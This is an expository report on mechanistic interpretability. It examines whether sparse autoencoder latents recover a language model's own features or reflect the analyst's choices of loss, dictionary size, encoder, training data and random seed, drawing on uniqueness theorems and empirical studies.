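# Do sparse dictionary features reveal a model's own concepts or the analyst's chosen basis?

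## What are sparse dictionary features, and what would make them the model's own?

Sparse dictionary features are directions in a neural network's internal activity that researchers find with dictionary learning, a family of methods that describe complicated signals as sums of a few elements from a long list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, use these features to split a network's activity into parts small enough to name, such as one for text in Arabic script and another for the Golden Gate Bridge. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a few active units out of many.

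Large SAEs yield millions of features. Many have clear labels, and changing some of these features changes what the network writes, but this doesn't prove that the network computes with them. An SAE might instead give one of many convenient descriptions of the network, depending on the method, its settings and its training data.

### Activations, neurons and directions

At each layer, a network holds a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for the piece of input it is processing. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each token (a word or part of a word) has a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds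 its result back. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers still use as a test case, the residual stream has 768 numbers for every token.

This complicates the search for natural units. One could rotate the whole stream, and every weight matrix that touches it to match, and the network would behave the same with entirely different coordinates. In theory, then, the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning no set of axes that the network's own operations treat differently from a rotated set. In practice, individual coordinates do stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

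Neurons, by contrast, do have a privileged basis. A neuron here means one hidden unit of a transformer's MLP layer (the feedforward block that follows attention), measured after its nonlinearity. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes before that step would change the computation. The simplest nonlinearity, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. But a single neuron often stands for more than one thing, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

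The linear representation hypothesis offers another candidate for the unit. It holds that each feature of the input is a direction in activation space, not necessarily one that lines up with a neuron, and that features combine by addition. If the features have directions w₁, w₂ and so on, and are present with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, the activation vector is

x = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + …

The standard illustration of the linear representation hypothesis comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Published counterexamples are evidence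 against the strong version. The weak version is very hard to refute, and the survey lists many papers, including much SAE work, that assume the hypothesis to justify a method.

Superposition is the further hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, spread out like the points of a pentagon. Overlap causes interference, because an active feature looks like a faint trace of its neighbours, but the interference is small if features rarely occur together. The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially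 with the dimension, so high-dimensional spaces have far more room for features than the two-dimensional example suggests. If real networks work this way, some polysemantic neurons are inevitable, and no rotation of the axes can give every feature its own axis. Describing all the features would take more directions than the activation vector has entries.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE tries to recover that list. Its encoder takes an activation vector x with n numbers and produces m numbers f₁ to fₘ, with m usually much larger than n:

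f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Its decoder turns these back into an approximation of the original vector:

x̂ = Df + b

Here E and D are matrices of weights, while b and c are vectors of constants. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one unit, the fixed vector which that unit adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activity. The full set of columns is the dictionary. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over millions or billions of activation vectors to make this loss small:

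loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term, the L1 penalty, grows with total activity and so pushes most of the f's to zero, and λ sets its strength. Nobody gives the SAE a list of concepts to look for. Shrinking every f and stretching D to compensate would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Bricken and colleagues held each decoder direction to length one.

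The L1 penalty has a side effect: it pulls down the activity of units that ought to be strongly active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped it in favour of a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero:

f = TopK(E(x − b))

The loss is then just the reconstruction error. L0, the usual measure of sparsity, is the number of units active on one input, and here it equals k.

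Suppose a vision network represents blueness along (1, 0) and squareness along (0, 1), and a picture of a blue square produces x = (3, 4). An SAE has three units, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Its encoder takes the dot product of x with the same three directions, b is zero, and the constants in c are −4, −4 and 0. The dot products are 3, 4 and 5. Adding c gives −1, 0 and 5, and the ReLU leaves 0, 0 and 5. The decoder multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 5 and returns (3, 4), so it reconstructs x perfectly from one active unit. A TopK encoder with k = 1 gives the same result by keeping only the 5.

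But activities of 3 for blue, 4 for square and 0 for "blue square" would also rebuild the vector perfectly, and they match the strengths of blue and square that the network put in. Their penalty is 7λ, compared with 5λ for the single unit, so training favours a "blue square" unit even though the network, by construction, has no separate feature for that combination. The colours and shapes come from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which uses an example with three of each. A dictionary of six units can represent all nine combinations with two units active at a time, while a dictionary of nine can give each combination its own unit and need only one active.

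In this report, a *latent* is one learned unit of an SAE, and a *feature* is a variable that the network itself is presumed to represent, whether or not any method has found it. In the example, "blue square" is a latent but not a feature. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, but Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer "latent" for the learned unit because "feature" already has several meanings.

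Even in the narrower sense, "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues considered three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture, would count as much as "cat". It could be any property that people understand, but a network that predicts protein structure may rely on chemistry nobody has described yet. They leaned towards the third definition, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, but admitted that it was slightly circular.

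### The search for true features

Researchers applied dictionary learning to word embeddings, and then to a 12-layer transformer, before superposition became the main reason for using it. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues built toy models whose features they had chosen by hand, so they could check the answer. In that setting, they wrote, superposition was the "ground truth" of the model and more than a useful interpretation after the fact. This gave dictionary learning a new goal, because if large networks had the same hidden structure, a good enough method might recover it. Lee Sharkey and collaborators tried sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer, Hoagy Cunningham and others extended the approach to larger models, and in October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*.

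In that study, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Larger dictionaries split broad latents into narrower ones. The smallest dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A dictionary of 4,096 had one mostly for letters in base64, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that decodes to ordinary text. From such cases, the team conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarised more coarsely. They were more cautious in the rest of the paper. They said they were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and they allowed that the "correct number of features" might be an ill-posed question.

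Researchers then applied SAEs to larger models. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and when they turned it up, the model steered its answers towards the bridge. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, which shows that the SAE still left out a good deal that GPT-4 relies on.

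By 2025 the early hope had weakened. Sharkey and colleagues, in a review with contributors from many of the field's main groups, listed as an open question whether superposition is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful". Leask and colleagues argued that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a unique, complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that plain neurons, which SAEs were supposed to improve on, are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

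### What "the model's own" could mean

The phrase covers at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

One criterion for calling features the model's own is identifiability, which means that the activations and the method's assumptions admit only one dictionary, up to relabelling and rescaling. Reconstruction alone leaves far more freedom than that. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that replacing the dictionary D by DB and the latents f by B⁻¹f, for any invertible matrix B, gives exactly the same reconstruction because the two changes cancel. A sparsity penalty on each latent removes most of this freedom, since only reorderings and sign flips are guaranteed to leave the penalty unchanged. But this restricts only the symmetries of the loss, and two dictionaries that aren't related by such a symmetry could still score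 equally well. Yao and colleagues also say that sparsity reduces the ambiguity but does not, in general, eliminate it.

An SAE is trained on activation vectors, not on what later layers do with them, so its latents could reflect patterns in the training text that the network does not act on. Bricken and colleagues raised this worry about their own method and tested it by intervention. For example, they studied a latent for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When they subtracted the latent's contribution from the MLP activations and ran the rest of the network, the network's predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse. The SAE was not trained on those predictions, so the result is independent evidence that the network uses the latent's direction.

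For the model to use a feature, later layers must also be able to read it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) formally distinguishes linear representation, where features add up to the activation vector, from linear accessibility, where the next layer can read a feature off with a linear map. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly because stronger dictionary-learning algorithms might recover features that the network itself cannot read.

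The strongest claim is that the network treats these units differently from other descriptions of the same activity. In the blue square example, suppose the next layer reads colour from the first number and shape from the second. Subtracting the "blue square" latent takes (3, 4) to (0, 0), and the network stops outputting both "blue" and "square", as the label predicts. Yet nothing in the network handles blue squares as such, and removing blue and square separately would have had the same effect. Supporting the strongest claim would require some operation, such as a threshold or a nonlinearity, that acts on the latent's direction and not on the alternatives. Neurons have such an operation by construction, though they may still mean nothing to a reader. The architecture does not provide one for directions in the residual stream.

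A latent can pass one test and fail another. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of later layers instead of rebuilding its own input. Both latents respond to the word "green" and raise the probability of green-related words. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. Even if every training run produced that second latent, making it look identifiable, it would still fail a test of use on this question. However, it also fed into latents for hexadecimal colour codes, and when the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue. A claim that the network uses a latent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task.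 Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and the team picked its ten groups of look-alike latents to illustrate the pattern, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common it is.

Someone who regards the dictionary as a coordinate system can accept all of this. On that view, the loss, dictionary size and training data determine the latents, within limits set by the network. A low loss cannot make a dictionary correct, because, as Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input would reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each point its own latent, but would have no structure. Leask and colleagues call the choice of size subjective and advise trying several widths to see which suits the task. The training data also matter. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests,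 while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. A dictionary that depends on these choices can still be useful, just as longitude is useful for navigation even though its zero at Greenwich is a convention.

Latitude is less conventional, because the Earth's rotation picks out the poles, and a dictionary might likewise be partly discovered and partly chosen. The early evidence for discovery was agreement between networks. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers from different random starting points and matched each SAE latent from one with its closest counterpart in the other. The median correlation between partners was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. We would not expect an arbitrary choice of coordinates to recur like that. But both transformers had learned from the same text, and both SAEs had the same settings, so some of the agreement could come from a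 pattern in the text or a shared bias in the method.

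## Can sparsity alone pick out one correct dictionary?

Agreement between training runs would be easier to interpret if we could prove that only one sparse dictionary fits a network's activations. Yao and colleagues point out that reconstruction alone can't prove this. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, and every activation vector has the form (t, 0) or (0, t). The horizontal and vertical axes reconstruct these points perfectly, but so does any rotated pair.

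Sparsity can distinguish between sets of axes that fit the data equally well. On the original axes, each point needs only one non-zero number. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the point (1, 0) becomes (0.71, −0.71), which needs two. The sum of the numbers' sizes, which the L1 penalty measures, also rises from 1 to about 1.41, so the original axes are sparser by both measures. This works only because the points lie on lines. If they formed a round cloud, every rotation would be equally sparse.

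An SAE's dictionary has more directions than the activation space has dimensions. This leaves open whether a vector has a single sparsest code (a list of latent activities) for a given dictionary and, separately, whether the activation vectors determine the dictionary itself.

### One code for a given dictionary

The answer for a given dictionary depends on how much its directions overlap. Let μ, the mutual coherence, be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of them, which is 0 if all are perpendicular and 1 if some pair is parallel. Donoho and Elad proved the classical result in 2003, and Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, review it. If a code rebuilds a vector exactly and satisfies

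L0 < (1 + 1/μ)/2

then every other code for that vector has more active latents.

To see why, suppose two different codes rebuild the same vector. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of directions that adds up to zero. If the directions barely overlap, only a large number of them can cancel out, and two very sparse codes don't have enough active latents between them.

Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more directions than dimensions. For m directions in n dimensions, μ is at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))), a limit known as the Welch bound. The largest dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* had 131,072 latents. For that many directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions,

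μ ≥ √(126,976 / (4,096 × 131,071)) ≈ 0.0154

so 1/μ is at most about 65, and the guarantee stops at 33 active latents. An SAE with an L0 of 64 or 320 would fall outside it. Even the figure of 33 assumes that the directions are spread as evenly as geometry allows. A single pair with a cosine similarity of 0.5 lowers the limit to 1.5, and the guarantee then covers only codes with one active latent.

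This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so codes beyond the limit may still be unique. A sharper test uses the spark of the dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that can sum to zero with nonzero weights. Any code with fewer active latents than half the spark is the unique sparsest one. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the spark is 4,097 with probability one, so codes with up to 2,048 active latents would be unique. But a trained dictionary isn't random, and Bruckstein and colleagues note that computing the spark is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code.

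A code can be the unique sparsest one and still not match how the network built the vector. In the earlier three-latent SAE, the "blue square" direction (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.8 with "square", so the theorem's limit is 1.125 active latents. Using "blue square" alone to encode (3, 4) takes one active latent, which is below the limit, so this is the unique sparsest code even though the network built that vector from blue and square.

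Real SAEs also reconstruct imperfectly, which allows more alternative codes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same directions but differ in which latents they activate. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens with trained dictionaries.

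Nelson and colleagues also show that codes are nearly unique if multiplying a code f by the dictionary D roughly preserves its length, for the combinations of latents that occur in the data. They modified the SAE to bring it closer to classical dictionary learning, for example by letting latents take negative values, and report that the resulting dictionaries meet this condition. They use "identifiability" to mean that repeated training gives nearly the same dictionary and codes. They treat this as a prerequisite for recovering a network's true features, since a method that gives different answers each time can't be recovering them. Identifiability doesn't guarantee that the features are the true ones, though, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

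Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. When L0 is below the coherence limit, two practical methods, adding one direction at a time and minimising L1, are certain to find it. A standard SAE encoder instead applies one linear map and a threshold, which Nelson and colleagues suspect is too simple to reproduce the solutions that the theory covers.

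### One dictionary for a given set of activations

An SAE has to learn its dictionary as well. Suppose exactly two features are active on every input. Inputs that combine features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and inputs that combine features 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet in a line along the direction of feature 1. If there are enough inputs, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs them from two latents at a time has to reproduce the same planes, and therefore the same lines.

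Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved in 2006 that a dictionary can be unique in this sense, up to the order and scale of its directions. Their conditions, as Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, set them out, are demanding:

- Every input has exactly k active features.
- Every possible set of k features occurs in at least k + 1 inputs, with strengths varied enough that those inputs span all k dimensions.
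- Inputs with different sets of active features don't line up by coincidence.
- No two different codes with k active features produce the same vector.

The 2006 proof placed similar conditions on the rival dictionary and its codes. Hillar and Sommer removed those conditions and required only that the rival rebuild the data with at most k active latents. As a result, their main theorem needs more data.

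The 2006 theorem requires far more data than anyone could collect. With 131,072 features and 33 active at a time, there are about 10¹³² possible sets of active features, and the theorem requires 34 examples of each. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors. The theorem's requirement is sufficient for the proof, but less data might be enough. *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) shows that a much smaller selection of feature sets can be enough, and that when the data are slightly noisy, the error in the recovered directions grows only in proportion to the noise. How many samples are necessary remains an open problem.

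Garfinkle and Hillar also need an upper limit on the size of the learned dictionary, since otherwise it could give every input its own direction. Their theorem allows some surplus latents, but when inputs have more than one active feature, each surplus latent reduces the number of features guaranteed to be recovered by at least one. If the dictionary is twice the true size, the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery of any features. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so we can't check whether an SAE is within this limit.

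All these theorems assume that the data are sparse sums of a fixed list of directions. They show that the right dictionary can be recovered if the linear representation hypothesis and the other conditions hold, but they can't show that a given network meets those conditions.

### Colours and shapes

In the larger example from Leask and colleagues, which has three colours and three shapes, the loss is also lower with "blue square" latents than with separate colour and shape latents. Suppose the network represents each colour and shape along its own direction of length 1, with all six directions perpendicular, and every object has one colour and one shape, each with strength 1. The vector for a blue square then has length √2.

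With six latents, each object needs two at activity 1, so L0 = 2 and L1 = 2. With nine latents, each combination has its own direction, halfway between its colour and shape directions. Each object then needs only one latent, at activity √2, so L0 = 1 and L1 = √2 ≈ 1.41, which makes the L1 penalty 29% lower than with six.

An ordinary SAE can produce this second code exactly if each latent's encoder weights are twice its decoder direction and its constant is −√2. For a blue square, the "blue square" latent computes 2√2 − √2 = √2. A latent that matches only the colour or only the shape computes √2 − √2 = 0, and one that matches neither computes a negative number, which the ReLU sets to zero.

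The uniqueness theorems don't rule this out, because they require the strengths of blue and square to vary across blue squares, and in this example every blue square is the same point. If the strengths varied, a single latent could no longer rebuild every blue square, but a "blue square" latent could still lower the L1 penalty. For example, suppose this latent again has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a new object is at (4, 3). Using blue and square separately gives a penalty of 4 + 3 = 7. Using 3.75 units of "blue square" and 1.75 of blue gives the same vector with a penalty of 5.5.

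### What an optimal dictionary can contain

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) works out which dictionaries can be optimal under the L1 loss, without assuming anything about how the data arose. It shows that the preference for conjunctions is general. If two latents with different directions are active on an input, a single latent pointing at that input would reconstruct it with less total activity, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two combined.

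With an unlimited number of latents, the best dictionary therefore gives each input its own latent, except that inputs on the same ray from the constant vector b can share one and inputs very close to b need none. In the colour and shape example, the nine objects lie on nine rays, so the splitting would stop at nine latents. Activations in a language model are much more varied, and Dorrell expects latents to keep splitting as the dictionary grows. Under this loss, an unlimited dictionary would be closer to a list of the data, which counts against the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues that it would return a set of "true features".

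For dictionaries of ordinary size, Dorrell derives a condition that every optimal set of latents must satisfy. The condition uses activities shifted to average zero and scaled so that each latent's lowest value is −1. For a given latent, each input on which it is off defines a point whose coordinates are the activities of all the latents. The cosine similarities between that latent's direction and every direction in the dictionary, with their signs reversed, form another point, which must lie inside the smallest convex region containing the input points. Independent sparse latents satisfy this easily because the other latents still vary over their full range when the given one is off.

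An optimal dictionary cannot contain separate latents for a category and its subcategory, even if the network represents both. Suppose one latent is active for all dogs and another only for labradors. Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so both are at −1 and the region shrinks to a single point. The condition then requires the cosine similarity between the two directions to be exactly 1, which would make them the same latent.

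SAE researchers had already observed two ways that dictionaries avoid this. In feature splitting, several specific latents replace the general one, as with the base64 latents in *Towards Monosemanticity*. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but doesn't fire on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, a latent for words starting with S stays off for "short" because a more specific latent covers that word. Dorrell's result means that neither pattern is evidence that the network lacks the general concept.

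The same theory predicts that leaving one latent out of a dictionary can distort another. If a dictionary has a "dog" latent but none for labradors, the optimal "dog" direction absorbs part of the labrador direction, even when the network keeps the two perpendicular. The decoder direction for "dog" would then be a blend that the network doesn't use. The theory also explains why SAEs sometimes learn pairs of latents that point in opposite directions. When the penalty is weak, a quantity gets one latent if it is at its minimum value more than half the time, and two opposite latents otherwise.

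Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Among the roughly 14 million pairs formed by 3,700 sufficiently active latents, none violated the condition on the kind of web text the SAE was trained on. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent that responded to French loan words in English text was active across much of French Wikipedia, including every time a certain grammatical latent was active, so the two formed a hierarchy that the condition forbids. The test shows that the latents take the form the loss requires on the training text, but not whether the network's own features also have that form. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, and it describes ideal dictionary learning without the restrictions of a particular encoder.

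### What each encoder assumes

The type of SAE also limits which concepts its latents can pick out cleanly. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines the region of activation space where each latent is active. In a ReLU SAE, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of a JumpReLU SAE, which sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. A latent of either type can pick out a concept cleanly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, latents compete for k places, so each one covers a range of angles. A TopK SAE also activates the same number of latents for every input, which suits the data only if all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

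The team tested these predictions on artificial data in which clusters of points represented concepts. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters near the origin and others further out. A flat boundary could isolate the outer clusters but not the inner ones. They scored each latent with F1, which is 1 if the latent is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK latents scored somewhat poorly on both.

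They then built five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, each with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of the variance in a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adapted better, using more latents for higher-dimensional clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE, SpaDE, to handle both problems. Each of its latents has a prototype, a point in activation space, and responds according to how close the input is to that point. The latents' activities always add up to one, but any number of latents can be active at once. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the two-dimensional test.

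The researchers then tested the SAEs on real activations. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, some SpaDE latents matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In DINOv2, a vision model, they trained SAEs with 200 latents on images from ten classes. SpaDE's best latents matched the classes more closely than the other SAEs' did, with perfect scores for a few classes, such as French horns and petrol pumps.

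These results are good evidence that the choice of encoder affects which concepts an SAE can isolate, but weaker evidence that SpaDE finds the network's own features. The F1 scores measure agreement with human labels, and a network might not use "French horn" as a unit. The team also built SpaDE for the two properties it tested, and considered only concepts that exclude one another. It acknowledges that SpaDE itself assumes that distance separates concepts, and does not present it as the best SAE for every purpose. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a summary of the work, adds that plotting reconstruction against sparsity, the usual way to compare SAEs, isn't enough to judge how well they extract concepts.

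### Features that occur together

The uniqueness theorems need features to appear in many different combinations, but in real text some features often occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the way a network stores these features. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of a Wikipedia corpus, and trained small autoencoders to compress these lists into far fewer numbers and rebuild them. Because the words were the features, the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

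Overlap between features often helped this autoencoder rebuild its input, whereas in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues it was mostly noise to be kept small. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same passages, so the autoencoder gave them overlapping directions, and each helped to rebuild the other. The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones. Words connected with the Beatles were too rare to get nearly independent directions. The autoencoder could hardly rebuild "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but in 81% of the test passages that contained it, the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. These arrangements were most common when compression was severe or when training penalised large weights.

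If language models do the same, the conditions for uniqueness become harder to meet. Related features would have similar directions, which would raise μ and lower the number of active latents that the coherence guarantee covers. Some combinations of features would also occur too rarely to separate the features in them. Prieto and colleagues leave testing SAEs on this data to future work, so the size of the effect is unknown.

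They also show that similar shapes can have different origins. A network that learns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, arranges numbers in a circle because it computes with their sines and cosines, even though no two numbers occur together more often than others. In a related experiment, a network trained to give the compass direction from one US city to another had a map of the country in its internal vectors. When the researchers kept only the directions that encoded the map coordinates and replaced the rest, more than 90% of the dimensions, with their averages, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinates instead, it fell to 22%.

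The circle of months thus reflects which words occur together, while the circle of numbers encodes quantities that the network needs for its task. An SAE's loss depends only on the activation vectors, and two circles of the same shape would give the SAE the same vectors to fit. Prieto and colleagues could tell the circles apart because they knew which inputs occurred together and what the network had to compute.

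## Does the dictionary survive a change of size or random seed?

The uniqueness theorems rest on conditions that nobody can check in a language model, but researchers can test uniqueness more directly by training a second SAE on the same activations with a different number of latents or a different random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. Neither change affects the network under study. If SAEs find the network's own features, both should learn the same latents, apart from those that a smaller dictionary has no room for.

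### Splitting and absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a case of feature splitting in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs trained on its Gemma 2 language models. One SAE had separate latents for tokens that start with lower-case "l" and capital "L", rather than a single latent for both. The team doesn't regard this as much of a problem, because both latents are easy to recognise and either level of detail might suit a given task.

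Feature absorption is harder to notice. The "starts with S" latent that stays off for "short" comes from another Gemma Scope SAE and has an F1 score of 0.81. The model can spell "short", and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) correctly classifies it as starting with S. A different latent activates on "short" instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the first latent's similarity. But its activation is about five times as strong, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction to the reconstruction.

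Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the word's first letter. Switching off the "short" latent hurt the answer far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's decoder direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore relying on information about the letter S that the SAE had encoded in the "short" latent.

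They reproduced absorption in a toy model with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE merged their directions into a single latent and turned off the general feature's latent whenever the specific feature was present. They proved that this lowers the loss. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. It was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs, so a larger dictionary doesn't prevent it. The measured rates are probably too low, because the measure misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature.

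### Moving latents between dictionaries

If larger dictionaries only split latents, a small dictionary would be a coarse but complete summary of a large one. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller SAE.
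2. If the similarity is below a threshold, treat the latent as novel and add it to the smaller SAE.
3. If the similarity is above the threshold, treat it as a reconstruction latent, and swap it for the latents it resembles. Where several latents on both sides resemble one another, swap the whole group.
4. Measure how the reconstruction error changes.

The study used eight SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.

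Adding novel latents lowered the error on average, so the smaller SAEs had been missing information. The GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", while the closest latents in the 768-latent SAE have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller SAE's error rises by 0.59, twice as much as the larger SAE's. The same pattern held on average across the 657 latents that had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. By adding and swapping latents step by step, the team could turn the 768-latent SAE into one with 12,288 latents.

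This shows that the small dictionaries are incomplete, but Bricken and colleagues already allowed for that in their conjecture about "true features". A more serious problem for the conjecture is that some reconstruction latents closely resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. These reconstruction latents looked like combinations of the smaller SAE's latents, as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square".

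To test whether such latents can be split into simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split the latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

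Given only these labels for a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. The team concluded that latents in large SAEs are often not atomic, meaning they can be broken down further.

But this doesn't make "famous people" atomic either. Researchers chose the meta-SAE's size and sparsity, and it explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The decomposition also doesn't prove that the network lacks an Einstein feature. In Prieto and colleagues' small autoencoders, words that often appear together had overlapping directions, so a network could have a separate Einstein feature whose direction is close to those for science and Germany. A meta-SAE would find this overlap whether or not the network had a separate Einstein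 feature.

### Changing only the random seed

If there is only one right dictionary, changing the random seed should make no difference, since unlike a change of size, it doesn't give the SAE more or less room. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights.

Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers first paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the decoder directions and on the encoder directions, which determine when each latent is active. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

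By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the same layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Adding more runs increased the number of matched latents slowly. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

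Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so a good label doesn't mean that another run would find the same latent. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model using that description scored 0.865 out of 1 at telling passages where the latent was active from passages where it wasn't, but the latent's assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

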